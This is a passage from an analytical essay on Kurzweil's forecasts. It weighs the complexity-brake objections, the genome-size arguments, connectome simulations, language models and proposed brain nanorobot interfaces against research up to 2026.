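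Allen and Greaves thought a theory of the brain would come too slowly because neuroscience does not advance on a timetable. Nobody could have scheduled the discovery of long-term potentiation, the lasting strengthening of a synapse through use. Discoveries also tend to reveal further complications. *Existential risk from AI* quotes Allen and Greaves as saying that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more they have to extend their theories. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. They thought it was already slowing work on the brain, which The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying was "getting harder as we learn more".

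They rejected duplication because a diagram does not show how the parts behave. In their example, given in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, someone with a complete drawing of a bird's anatomy could not simulate its flight without also knowing how everything works together. They also thought AI research was a long way from building a mind from scratch and was subject to the same brake.

Kurzweil replies that software improves too. He cites a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining factor of 43,000. The example is impressive but narrow, because it was clear what a correct solution to the planning problem would look like. Allen and Greaves had in mind programs that nobody knew how to specify.

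The complexity brake is plausible, but it is hard to derive a date from it. AI Impacts points out that Allen and Greaves offer only qualitative claims, and that people with at least as much expertise disagree with them. The brake also can't operate forever, because studying the brain raises people's estimate of its complexity, not the complexity itself. At some point new findings must resolve questions faster than they raise new ones, and Allen and Greaves did not show that this point lies after 2045.

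Others thought that duplicating the brain could avoid the brake. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argues that scanning allows people to simulate systems they do not understand. Kurzweil (2000) similarly imagined copying his scanned brain into a neural computer in 2035, which would require understanding the brain's local processes but not the whole. In 2011, however, he denied proposing to simulate an entire brain "bottom up" without understanding how it processes information. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems* on Overcoming Bias, took this as a rejection of emulation without understanding. Hanson expects understanding to come slowly, so he thinks emulation is the more likely route. Kurzweil's two statements are compatible if the first is about uploading a person and the second is about building AI.

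### Koch's count of possible interactions

Christof Koch, then the chief scientist at Allen's institute, tried to quantify the difficulty in *Modular Biological Complexity* (2012). He argued that living systems contain large numbers of very different components, which interact across scales from nanometres to metres and from microseconds to years. To understand such a system completely, scientists would have to probe a large fraction of those interactions.

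Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain* describes Koch's calculation. Physicists can treat the atoms of an ideal gas statistically because they are all alike, but the parts of a brain differ. Koch therefore calculated the number of ways to divide *n* different components into groups, called the Bell number, Bₙ. Three components can stay separate, form one group, or split into a pair and a single in three ways, so B₃ = 5. Ten components can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and the sending side of a typical synapse has about 1,000 proteins.

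Koch then considered 2 million neurons in the visual cortex, whose Bell number has about 9.6 million digits. He found that even if the speed of testing kept rising as in Moore's law, the work would take on the order of 10 million years. Reaching a number of that size takes about 32 million doublings, so with the speed doubling every year, the work would still take tens of millions of years.

Exhaustive testing is therefore hopeless, but scientists rarely rely on it to understand anything. Koch himself suggested doing what engineers do with electronic circuits, which is to group the parts into modules and consider only how the modules interact. If the visual cortex consisted of ten modules, a laboratory that tested one grouping a second could test all 115,975 in less than a day and a half. Scientific American's writer doubted that anyone would soon have a list of the brain's modules, and added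 that they might change from moment to moment. Whether this approach can work depends heavily on how much of the brain is built from repeated parts, which is where Kurzweil thinks his case is strongest.

### The genome as a limit on the brain's design

Allen and Greaves contrasted the brain with a computer's rows of identical transistors. They thought evolution and the environment had refined each neural circuit individually. In a reply that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints at length, Kurzweil said this was "simply impossible" because the genome could not hold that much design information.

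The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values and so carries two bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil usually rounds up to 800 million. Much of the sequence is repetitive, so a compression program can store a repeated stretch once and record where the copies go. In *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Kurzweil estimates the compressed genome at 30 to 100 million bytes. In 2010 he used 50 million, assigned half to the brain, and equated the resulting 25 million bytes with a million lines of code.

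A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so listing the target of each of 100 trillion connections would take about 450 trillion bytes.

| What the bytes describe | Size |
|---|---|
| Whole genome, uncompressed | 750 million bytes |
| Whole genome, compressed (Kurzweil's 2010 figure) | 50 million bytes |
| The brain's share, by Kurzweil's estimate | 25 million bytes |
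| The target of every connection | About 450 trillion bytes |

The brain's share of the genome comes to one bit for every 500,000 connections, so genes can't specify each connection. They must give general rules that cells apply repeatedly, and chance and experience must determine the rest. Kurzweil is clearly right about this. His figures are rough, but an error of a factor of ten in any of them wouldn't change the conclusion.

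### Myers's objection

P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, had attacked the argument a year before Allen and Greaves wrote. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he argued that the genome contains a set of molecular tools with conditional rules for using them, not the brain's design. The brain forms as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Deriving a brain from the genome would require simulating all of that development.

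His examples were proteins. One of them, RHEB, is a small protein of 184 amino acids, which would take up about 12 bytes by Kurzweil's arithmetic. It helps control how cells grow and divide by activating one group of proteins and inhibiting another. Biologists learned this by altering proteins and measuring the effects, and they could not have calculated it from the sequence.

Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome and had used the genome only to show that the brain's design was simpler than people assumed. He had also predicted that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, as Myers had reported. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) accepts the first correction but finds the forecast too vague, since someone could claim at almost any point that scientists understand the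 brain's "basic functions".

Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that a small starting set of instructions does not limit the complexity of the result if the process keeps adding information. Counting the transistors in an Intel processor, for example, would not show that Microsoft Word is simple. He also complained that Kurzweil had never said how much scientists know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how fast the gap is closing. AI Impacts makes much the same complaint about Allen and Greaves, and both complaints are fair.

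### What a short description leaves out

Myers and Kurzweil were partly talking about different things. Kurzweil's bound limits the number of independent choices evolution made in designing the brain. Myers was asking how much work it would take to get from those choices to a working brain, and we can infer very little about that from the bound.

One reason is that the length of any description depends on what reads it. A living cell reads the genome, and the laws of chemistry determine much of the result. An engineer who wanted to run the 25 million bytes on a computer would first have to write a program that did what the cell does, and nobody knows how long that program would be. Kurzweil does not intend to run the genome, but his estimate of a million lines of code assumes that a programming language can express the brain's methods about as compactly as DNA does. The genome can't show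 whether this assumption is right, and it could even be too pessimistic, because evolution produces wasteful designs and a person might do the same job with less code.

Short descriptions can also be very hard to find. A modern encryption key is often only 32 bytes long, and no computer on Earth could find one by trying every possibility. There are 2 to the power of 200 million different strings of 25 million bytes.

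Another difficulty is that the bound applies only to the brain's inherited design, and an adult brain also contains what its owner has learned. Kurzweil accepts this and replies that AI systems can learn too. This seems to be his best answer, since a machine that learns needs only the brain's starting design or an equally good one. But it doesn't solve the problem for uploading, which must also copy what the person has learned.

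One of Myers's examples was the folding problem, which is to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. In 2010 he called it an essential first step that biologists had not solved. A decade later AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted most protein shapes almost as accurately as laboratory measurements. It had trained on roughly 170,000 known structures, and its designers did not need a complete theory of how proteins fold. Researchers' ability to predict protein shapes had advanced much faster than their ability to explain folding. Myers was still right that no computer would be able to derive everything a protein does from its sequence by 2020.

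### Repeating pattern recognisers

Knowing the maximum size of the brain's design does not reveal what the design is. Kurzweil proposed one in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), dividing the neocortex into about 300 million pattern recognisers of about 100 neurons each. A low-level recogniser might respond to the crossbar of a capital A, one at the next level to the letter, and a higher one to the word "APPLE". Signals also travel downwards, so someone who has read "APPL" already expects an E. Kurzweil took the idea partly from the statistical models he had used for speech recognition.

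Neuroscientists have long noticed that the cortex looks uniform, with six layers almost everywhere. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) considers whether this regular structure implies that a single algorithm processes many kinds of input. Kurzweil says that brain regions are often simpler than the neurons they contain. If so, modellers can capture what a region does and ignore most of its chemistry, as Lloyd Watts did with hearing.

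Similar-looking circuits may still do different things. *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex*, the abstract of a talk, reports no consensus on what the shared computation might be and little evidence that a uniform system can handle abstract tasks such as language. It notes that different parts of the cortex use different genes. Myers accepted that the cortex repeats its elements in broad arrays, but he compared individual neurons to snowflakes and thought that a brain of identical modules would not work. Kurzweil put the number of modules at about a billion in 2010 and 2011, three times the figure in the book. The number is his own rough estimate, and nobody has observed the units directly.

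### Worms, flies and the Human Brain Project

The roundworm *C. elegans* is the strongest counterexample to the idea that wiring diagrams can explain behaviour. Biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of its 302 neurons since 1986. The diagram helped them find several circuits, including the one that makes the worm back away from a touch, but forty years later nobody can use it to simulate the worm's behaviour convincingly on a computer.

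The diagram shows where the synapses are but not how strong they are, and often not whether they excite or inhibit. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated worm neurons one at a time and measured the effect on more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what the anatomy predicted. Some travelled outside the synapses, through chemicals that drift from one neuron to another. Allen and Greaves expected this sort of complication.

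Work on the fruit fly has been more encouraging, although the fly's brain has several hundred times as many neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple computer model of nearly the whole fly brain. They took the wiring from the connectome and used each neuron's likely neurotransmitter to decide whether it excites or inhibits others. When they switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts for feeding. The model also predicted which other neurons take part, and experiments in living flies confirmed most of these predictions.

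In the same year, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues combined a connectome with machine learning. They fixed the wiring among 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system but left the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses open. Training the network to detect motion filled in much of this missing information. The trained model's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, though the researchers had not trained it on those measurements.

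However, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025 that two simulated networks can have the same connections and perform the same task with quite different internal activity. Recordings from a fraction of the neurons removed most of the ambiguity. More data therefore improves predictions if it is the right kind. The fly models are still far from simulating a complete fly. They leave out most slow chemical signalling, and the Shiu model does not learn.

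The Human Brain Project tried to go much further. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. A reader used this forecast against Myers in the comments on his second post. Markram's group had already spent years on a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex. In 2013 the European Union selected the project for funding, with a planned budget of about a billion euros over a decade. The following year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed a letter criticising its management and narrow aims, and Markram lost control of the project.

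The project ended in 2023, having spent about €600 million without simulating a human brain. It had produced a detailed brain atlas, a shared computing platform and personalised brain models that doctors were testing for epilepsy surgery. Markram's best-known simulation, from 2015, covered about 31,000 rat neurons. The project's failure supports Allen and Greaves's argument about duplication. It is weaker evidence against Kurzweil, who had said in 2011 that he was not proposing to simulate a brain from the bottom up. However, his forecast of effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s has also failed.

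### The route that worked

Meanwhile, engineers built capable AI without needing a scan or a theory of the brain. A language model starts as a network of numerical weights set at random. It predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of human writing, and a training program adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the network can answer questions, write programs and translate. Developers then train it further on human judgements and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

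The results by 2026 are strong, though uneven. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised set of 43 research-level mathematics problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, it scored 62.7 percent under the ARC Prize Foundation's standard conditions. The best score the foundation had recorded in March was about half a percent. Open-ended research is harder. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

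Allen and Greaves had considered building a mind from scratch, but they expected the brake to apply there too. A reader quoted in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* thought at the time that Allen was too focused on copying human intelligence, and was right. The brake may well apply to understanding neural networks, because researchers can explain only parts of what a large network does, but they were able to train large networks without understanding them fully.

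Kurzweil presents the success of neural networks as a vindication. In his 2024 book he describes deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, and he argues that such networks had mainly lacked computing power. He deserves a good deal of credit. The basic idea of a neural network came from biology, and the first networks to recognise images well had a layout based on experiments on the visual cortex of cats. He was also right that far more computing would make an old idea powerful.

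Even his genome argument fits these networks rather well. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program, defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines of code, while a large model has hundreds of billions of learned weights. A short design and a lot of experience can produce something very complicated. (Myers could point out that the 600 lines call on enormous software libraries, much as the genome relies on the cell.)

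But the biology behind these networks dates mostly from the 1940s to the 1960s, and none of it came from the exponential improvement in brain scanning that Kurzweil described. Language models do not use the pattern recognisers of his 2012 book, and neuroscientists have not found the standard training method at work in the brain. He came closest to what happened in his 2011 reply, when he said that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain performs similar functions. He presented brain research there as a way to accelerate AI, a much weaker claim than premise 3.

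Premise 3 is therefore wrong about where the software would come from, but Kurzweil's date for human-level AI no longer depends on it, so slow progress in brain scanning need not delay such a machine. Slow progress is a greater risk to the merger. Kurzweil expected machines that worked by the brain's own methods, which might have been comparatively easy to attach to a brain. A language model stores information in a form that has no known correspondence to anyone's neurons, so an interface would have to translate between the two. Engineers may be able to train that translation too, but they would need recordings from a great many neurons in living people.

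## Nanorobots in the brain: the proposed interface

Kurzweil proposes sending nanorobots to large numbers of neurons in a living person. He prefers them to surgical implants because they could work at billions of sites without an operation. They could also leave on command, which would make the procedure reversible, and new software could switch them from one task to another. Reversibility probably has limits, though, because a brain that had learned to rely on the robots would not return to its earlier state when they left.

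### Scanning, virtual reality and the neocortex

Kurzweil gives the robots three jobs of very different difficulty. The easiest is scanning the brain from inside, because the robots only have to record. They can work gradually and leave when they finish.

For virtual reality, the robots would sit beside every nerve connection coming from the eyes, ears and skin. They would do nothing while the person wanted ordinary experience. To create a virtual scene, they would suppress the real signals and substitute those the scene would produce. If the person then decided to walk, the robots would intercept the commands to the muscles, keep the real legs still and move a virtual pair. This requires sending signals as well as recording them, but the signals go into nerves whose code researchers can study directly, for example by showing an eye a picture and seeing which fibres respond.

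The merger depends on connecting the neocortex to computers outside the brain. In a 2014 talk, Kurzweil said that nanobots would "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". Two nanobots could add a connection between distant neurons if one detected when the first neuron fired and signalled the other to make the second fire. The signal could pass through simulated neurons in a computer on the way. Connecting the neocortex is much harder than producing virtual reality because what a neuron deep in the cortex responds to depends on what the person has learned.

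The Max Planck Institute's neuron transistors, which Kurzweil cites as a precedent, let scientists control the movements of a living leech from a computer. In 2001 he thought size and cost were the only obstacles to robots that could do the same.

### The 2019 design

Robert Freitas of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California has produced the most detailed designs for medical nanorobots, including a mechanical red blood cell, a robot that digests microbes and another that replaces the chromosomes in a cell. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), he also considered how robots might monitor neurons. He later worked on this with Nuno Martins, who was writing a doctoral thesis on recording the activity of a whole living brain.

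Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019) turned that work into a proposal for connecting brains to the internet in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, a "Hypothesis and Theory" article in *Frontiers in Neuroscience*. The twelve co-authors included Amara Angelica, who worked at Kurzweil's own company, and Freitas. The group thought such an interface might be possible within 20 to 30 years, or between 2039 and 2049, so even sympathetic engineers expected it later than Kurzweil did. Martins was more cautious in Medical Xpress' *A future 'human brain/cloud interface' will give people instant access* (2019), where he said it could become a reality "before the turn of the century".

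The design uses four kinds of robot. Their volumes are in cubic micrometres (µm³), and a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre.

| Robot | Number | Volume of each | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoneurobot | 86 billion | 10 µm³ | Sits inside a neuron, where its signals usually begin |
| Gliabot | 85 billion | 10 µm³ | Sits inside a glial cell (a supporting cell) and helps to pass on data |
| Synaptobot | 24 to 242 trillion | 0.5 µm³ | Monitors between one and ten synapses |
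| Transport robot | About 1 trillion | 20 µm³ | Delivers 24 synaptobots at a time |

The numbers of neurons, glial cells and synapses are estimates based on brain tissue. The robots have been proposed but not built, and the pictures in the article are artists' impressions.

A full set of synaptobots would take up about 120 cubic centimetres, or 9 percent of the brain. Martins and colleagues consider this just within the safe limit of 1 to 10 percent that Freitas recommends, but they leave out the 30 cubic centimetres of optical fibre that the design needs. With the fibre and the other resident robots, the total comes to about 11 percent, which is over the limit. The smaller fleet, in which each synaptobot monitors ten synapses, would bring the total to about 3 percent. Even that is three times the share that Marblestone and colleagues allowed for recording equipment in a mouse brain.

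### From a vein to a synapse

Medical staff would inject the robots into the bloodstream, which would carry them to the brain's capillaries. Capillaries are typically about 40 micrometres apart, so every neuron is within two or three cells of one. In Kurzweil's 2001 account the robots stay in the capillaries, but Martins and colleagues send theirs into the surrounding tissue, where recording is much easier. By their figures, a ball of brain tissue 20 micrometres in radius contains about 6,000 synapses. A robot in a capillary would have to distinguish thousands of them from a distance, while a synaptobot would sit beside the synapse it records.

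To get there, the robots must cross the blood–brain barrier. The cells that line the brain's capillaries are sealed tightly together, and the barrier hinders about 98 percent of small molecules. Martins and colleagues suggest that the robots first look for natural gaps, which can be half a micrometre wide, but an endoneurobot would be about 2.2 micrometres across. Also, one of the studies they cite for these gaps examined disrupted blood vessels in frogs.

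White blood cells are a better model for crossing the blood-brain barrier. They are 7 to 10 micrometres wide and squeeze between the cells lining the blood vessels, which keep a seal around them as they pass. The lining cells actively help them through, so a robot would need to trigger the same response. Doctors can also open the barrier temporarily with ultrasound or a drug called mannitol. Some nanoparticles can cross the barrier, but at least 90 percent of the particles injected into a vein end up in other tissues. According to Medical Xpress, getting the robots safely into the brain may be the greatest challenge.

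Each transport robot would make about ten round trips, for about ten trillion deliveries in total. It would release its synaptobots in the body of a neuron, and they would travel along the cell's branches to the synapses. To avoid damaging the cell, they would move no faster than about one micrometre a second, roughly the speed of the cell's own mitochondria. Reaching a synapse ten centimetres away would take 28 hours. Some branches are less than half a micrometre wide, and the authors accept that a few robots might not fit.

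The endoneurobots would settle in the first stretch of the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Most of the neuron's electrical spikes begin there.

### From a synapse to the cloud

A transistor on the synaptobot would detect each voltage spike, which lasts about a millisecond. *Action Potential Monitoring Using Neuronanorobots* (Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas, 2015) describes a theoretical design for this sensor. The sensor would have the volume of a cube 15 nanometres wide and could time a spike to within a tenth of a millisecond, which is precise enough for the fastest human neurons, which fire up to 800 times a second. Laboratories have already recorded from inside single cells with nanowire transistors, so the principle works, but those devices are not free-moving robots.

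The synaptobot would pass its reading to the endoneurobot in the same neuron, sometimes with help from a gliabot. The reading would then travel through a network of optical fibres to central units, which would send it to a supercomputer outside the body and on to the cloud.

Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012), in *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, estimated that the brain's synapses process 4.3 × 10¹⁵ spikes a second, which would take 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits a second to record. The proposed fibre network could carry 10¹⁸ bits a second, about 18 times as much. It would give off 4 to 6 watts of heat, roughly a quarter of what the brain produces. All these figures are calculations, and the data rate is especially uncertain. Earlier estimates of the brain's processing rate, which were not all of the same quantity, ranged from about 10¹¹ to 10²⁹ bits a second.

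The estimate also counts the same information many times, because each spike goes to about 2,800 synapses. The 2012 paper acknowledges that the estimate may therefore be an upper limit. Recording each neuron's output only once would reduce the rate to about 2 × 10¹³ bits a second. This difference matters a lot when sending the data outside the head. MAREA, an undersea cable across the Atlantic, carries about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits a second, so the full stream from one brain would fill about 345 cables of that capacity, while the reduced stream would use an eighth of one. Martins and colleagues propose sending only the data relevant to what the person is doing. That would help, but the system would first have to identify the relevant spikes.

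Each synaptobot would also carry a computer capable of 100 million operations a second. The full fleet could perform 2.4 × 10²² operations a second, about 1.2 million times Kurzweil's 2001 figure for a human brain. Anyone with these robots would hardly need the cloud for extra computing power. Martins and colleagues do not say how much power the robots would use.

### The return signal

The 2019 article is much vaguer about how signals would get back into the brain. It predicts that the robots will "interact with" neurons and produce sensations that people could not tell from real ones, but it describes no mechanism for this. That is probably because the design grew out of work on recording in the 2012 and 2015 papers, which were about monitoring the brain and preserving the information in it.

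Making a neuron fire is probably not the hardest part. The neuron transistors show that electronics can trigger a neuron, and an endoneurobot would be well placed to do so because it would sit where spikes normally begin.

Timing is more of a problem. A message takes about 90 milliseconds to travel from New York to London and back, while a neuron's spike lasts about one. That delay would hardly matter when looking up a fact, but it would prevent a computer on another continent from taking part in the rapid exchanges between neighbouring neurons. A synthetic neocortex that worked closely with the biological one would therefore have to be nearby.

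### Building trillions of robots

Martins and colleagues want to build the robots from diamondoid, a group of stiff, diamond-like materials. The proposed method is atomically precise assembly, in which a tool would press a few reactive atoms against a chosen spot until they bonded, then repeat the process with more atoms. Scientists have moved individual atoms with microscopes since 1989, but nobody has built a working diamondoid robot this way. Freitas and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle lead a collaboration that aims to build a "nanofactory" for mass production. The 2012 paper assumes that someone will solve the manufacturing problems.

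By a rough calculation, a synaptobot made of solid diamond would contain about 90 billion atoms. A tool that placed a million atoms a second would need about a day to build one robot. A factory would need more than 600 billion such tools to make the full fleet for one person in a year.

Kurzweil's solution is self-replication, which he considers the cheapest way to make robots in such numbers. After 48 doublings, a single robot would become more than enough for one brain. But the doublings might not stop, and another 48 would turn 120 cubic centimetres of robots into about 34 cubic kilometres if the raw materials lasted. Kurzweil compares this to cancer and accepts that a fault in whatever limits replication could endanger everything physical, living or not. Robots made in a nanofactory would not need to copy themselves, which seems safer.

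Kurzweil supports two safeguards. The Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, proposed that developers agree not to make anything that can replicate in a natural environment. Merkle proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which replicating machines carry no instructions for copying themselves and must get them from a secure central server. If the server stops sending them, replication stops. A stray machine could not multiply on its own, and without stored instructions, errors could not build up over generations as they do in living cells.

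The broadcast architecture defends well against accidents, but much less well against someone who takes over the server or deliberately builds a machine that stores its own instructions. Kurzweil recognises that whoever controls robots in people's brains might be able to control their thoughts, and he also calls for regulation and technical defences similar to antivirus software.

### How a computation would become a thought

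Suppose all of this worked, and someone who spoke no Hungarian wanted to know its word for bread. The system would have to recognise the question, find the answer and get it into the person's mind.

Freitas proposed a modest way to do the first part. If a person deliberately recalls a particular number or image, roughly the same pattern of activity should appear in the same small blocks of brain tissue each time. Robots could learn to treat such patterns as commands without decoding their meaning. He cited an experiment in monkeys in which the activity of 16 neurons was enough to identify every item in a sequence of five. But he estimated that this channel would carry only 0.1 to 1 bit a second. Choosing one entry from a list of a million takes about 20 bits, so each choice would take at least 20 seconds, and most people could type the question faster.

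The simplest way to deliver the answer would be through the senses. Martins and colleagues suggest a virtual assistant, or text that floats in the person's field of vision. This would be convenient, but it would work much like a phone, and the person would still do all the thinking with a biological brain.

For the person simply to know the word, the system would have to create a memory. It would need to find the neurons that this person uses for bread and for the sounds of the word, then strengthen the right connections between them without disturbing other memories that use the same synapses. Synaptobots are designed to measure synapses, and the 2019 article does not explain how they would change them. The article refers to "injecting" facts and skills such as playing the piano, but concedes that injected facts may not bring understanding.

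One experiment has been cited as a first demonstration of "instant learning". In it, people improved at a visual task after learning to produce a particular pattern of activity in their visual cortex. They learned to do this gradually, over several days, with feedback from a brain scanner, and no information was written into their brains. The experiment shows that brain activity can be trained without showing people the picture they are learning to see.

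Training is probably also the best answer available to Kurzweil. An artificial network could stimulate a fixed set of neurons, and the brain might gradually learn what the signals meant, as people with cochlear implants learn to understand speech. The software could also adapt to the brain. Over months or years, the person might come to use the network as naturally as a part of the brain. However, this would be slow, and each person would have to train separately. Machines can copy a skill in seconds, as Kurzweil points out, but the biological part of the brain still could not.

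It is also unclear how much of the computing outside the brain would count as the person's own thinking. Kurzweil expects the nonbiological part to dominate because it will perform far more calculations per second. But a remote computer could do a million times as much work as the brain and send back only its conclusion. The person might experience that conclusion as a sudden idea, without access to the reasoning behind it. Comparing calculations per second would not be enough to determine whether the person is thinking with the machine or just receiving its advice.

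## Physical obstacles to brain nanorobots, and the devices that exist

Martins and colleagues propose rigid robots, mostly one to three micrometres across, that would have to work in warm, salty water. Scientists have argued since the early 2000s about whether anyone could build such machines and whether they would run. Engineers have meanwhile made wireless implants smaller than a grain of salt, so some of the argument can now be checked against existing devices.

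### Rigid machinery in water

The physicist Richard Jones set out the best-known objections in *The future of nanotechnology*, published in Physics World in 2004. He argues that if a submarine were shrunk to the size of a cell, viscosity would overwhelm its momentum, water molecules would constantly knock it about (Brownian motion), and surface forces would make it stick to the first thing it touched.

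The Reynolds number, which compares momentum with viscosity, is about a million for a human swimmer. It is about a millionth for a robot one micrometre wide moving at one micrometre a second, the speed the 2019 design allows, so such a robot stops the moment its motor does. Brownian motion would also shift the robot by about a micrometre in any given direction during the first second, as far as its motor would carry it. But this random movement grows only with the square root of time. After an hour, the motor would have carried the robot 3,600 micrometres and Brownian motion about 70, so Brownian motion makes steering harder but does not prevent travel.

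Thermal motion is a bigger problem for the robot's own parts. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, Jones points out that gears and bearings need close tolerances, but parts this small flex constantly at room temperature. Computer simulations have also found more friction between sliding diamond surfaces than Eric Drexler estimated in *Nanosystems* (1992), the book on which most of these designs rely. Small diamond clusters can form a graphite-like surface layer. The robot's interior must also be a near-perfect vacuum because stray molecules would damage the mechanism, yet a medical robot has to exchange materials with body fluids.

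In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) answer a later article by Jones, calling his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". They argue that sealed housings would protect the gears, that most diamond crystals keep their structure if chemists cap the loose bonds at the surface, and that experiments have shown mismatched surfaces can slide with very little friction. A reader commenting on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* adds that laboratory microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature, despite thermal vibration.

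These are fair answers about single components, but nobody has tested a complete machine. Fuel would also need a way into a sealed housing. A robot that sensed only voltage and drew its power from light or sound would need no opening, so this objection is much weaker for a simple sensor than for a robot that burns glucose. Freitas and Merkle's own Nanofactory Collaboration keeps a list of unsolved problems and describes it as "almost certainly incomplete".

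Jones thinks rigid nanomachines are the least likely route to success, though he does not claim that they break any physical law. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* quotes an interview in which he says that shrinking mechanical engineering to atomic size will be much harder than many of Drexler's followers think. Freitas prefers machinery because it can move parts and energy along fixed channels, whereas cells mostly depend on diffusion. Jones sees that dependence as a strength, since proteins use the thermal motion that would shake a gearbox apart. In a 2008 article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Which ways to advanced nanotechnology*, he says he expects medical nanorobots to be "more bio than bot".

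### Drexler and Smalley on assembling atoms

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, thought that nobody could build the robots. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which Smalley and Drexler argued about it. Smalley had written in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit in the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

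Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, as enzymes and ribosomes do, and the atoms in each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. Known enzymes work in water, and living things cannot use them to make silicon crystals or steel. Without water, Smalley said, Drexler would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries".

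Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said conveyors would bring molecules together in a vacuum, and holding them in the right place would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the desired one. He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

Drexler won the argument about fingers, since Smalley was attacking a design that Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's much stronger objection was that mechanical force can drive only a few kinds of reaction, and only experiments can settle that. In 2003 a Japanese team used only mechanical force from a microscope tip to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back. Some such reactions therefore work, but the known ones are still far too few to build a robot. Kurzweil's *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (2003)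 sided with Drexler and predicted that molecular assembly would provide tools against poverty, pollution and disease by the 2020s. As of late 2026, no molecular assembler exists.

### Capillaries, immune cells and the MIT device

Kurzweil's robots would sit in the brain's capillaries, the narrowest of which are about as wide as a red blood cell. A single robot would fit easily, but robots that stuck together could block the vessel, and even a few blockages matter. In 2019, researchers at Cornell University found white blood cells stuck in about 2 percent of the brain capillaries of mice with an Alzheimer's-like disease. When they cleared the blockages, blood flow rose and the mice did better on memory tests within hours.

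The immune system also attacks foreign objects or walls them off. Freitas and Merkle reply that microscopic diamond is chemically inert and that engineers can control how proteins stick to a surface. That helps, but inserting even a harmless object into the brain injures tissue. Khalifa, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Injectable wireless microdevices*, describe rat experiments in which very small implants stayed in place for weeks, probably because scar tissue had formed around them. The scar helps hold the implant in place but also separates it from the neurons it is meant to reach.

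Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used immune cells instead. Yadav, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*, made discs 10 micrometres wide and 0.2 micrometres thick that turn near-infrared light into electricity. They attached each disc to a monocyte, a white blood cell that can cross the blood–brain barrier and travels to inflamed tissue. In a laboratory test, the hybrids crossed a cell barrier at about a third of the rate of ordinary monocytes, but at twelve times the rate of discs alone.

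The team inflamed a spot deep in the brains of mice by injecting a bacterial toxin, then injected 2 million of the disc-carrying monocytes into a vein. Three days later, about 14,000 discs had reached the brain. Almost none arrived when the team left out the monocytes or the inflammation. After the researchers shone light on the head for 20 minutes, the target area had about three times as many active neurons as in mice that had the discs but got no light. The effect faded within a few tens of micrometres. The team confirmed the response with electrodes, which recorded 14 of 64 neurons firing more after each pulse.

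This is the closest anyone has come to Kurzweil's injected interface, and it fits Jones's prediction because a living cell navigates and carries the disc through the barrier. The mice showed no ill effects in blood tests, behaviour or tissue samples, although the groups were small. MIT News suggests that the technology could make therapeutic implants "accessible to all", but on a page reviewed in July 2026, the NIH Common Fund still treats its safety and effectiveness in humans as undetermined.

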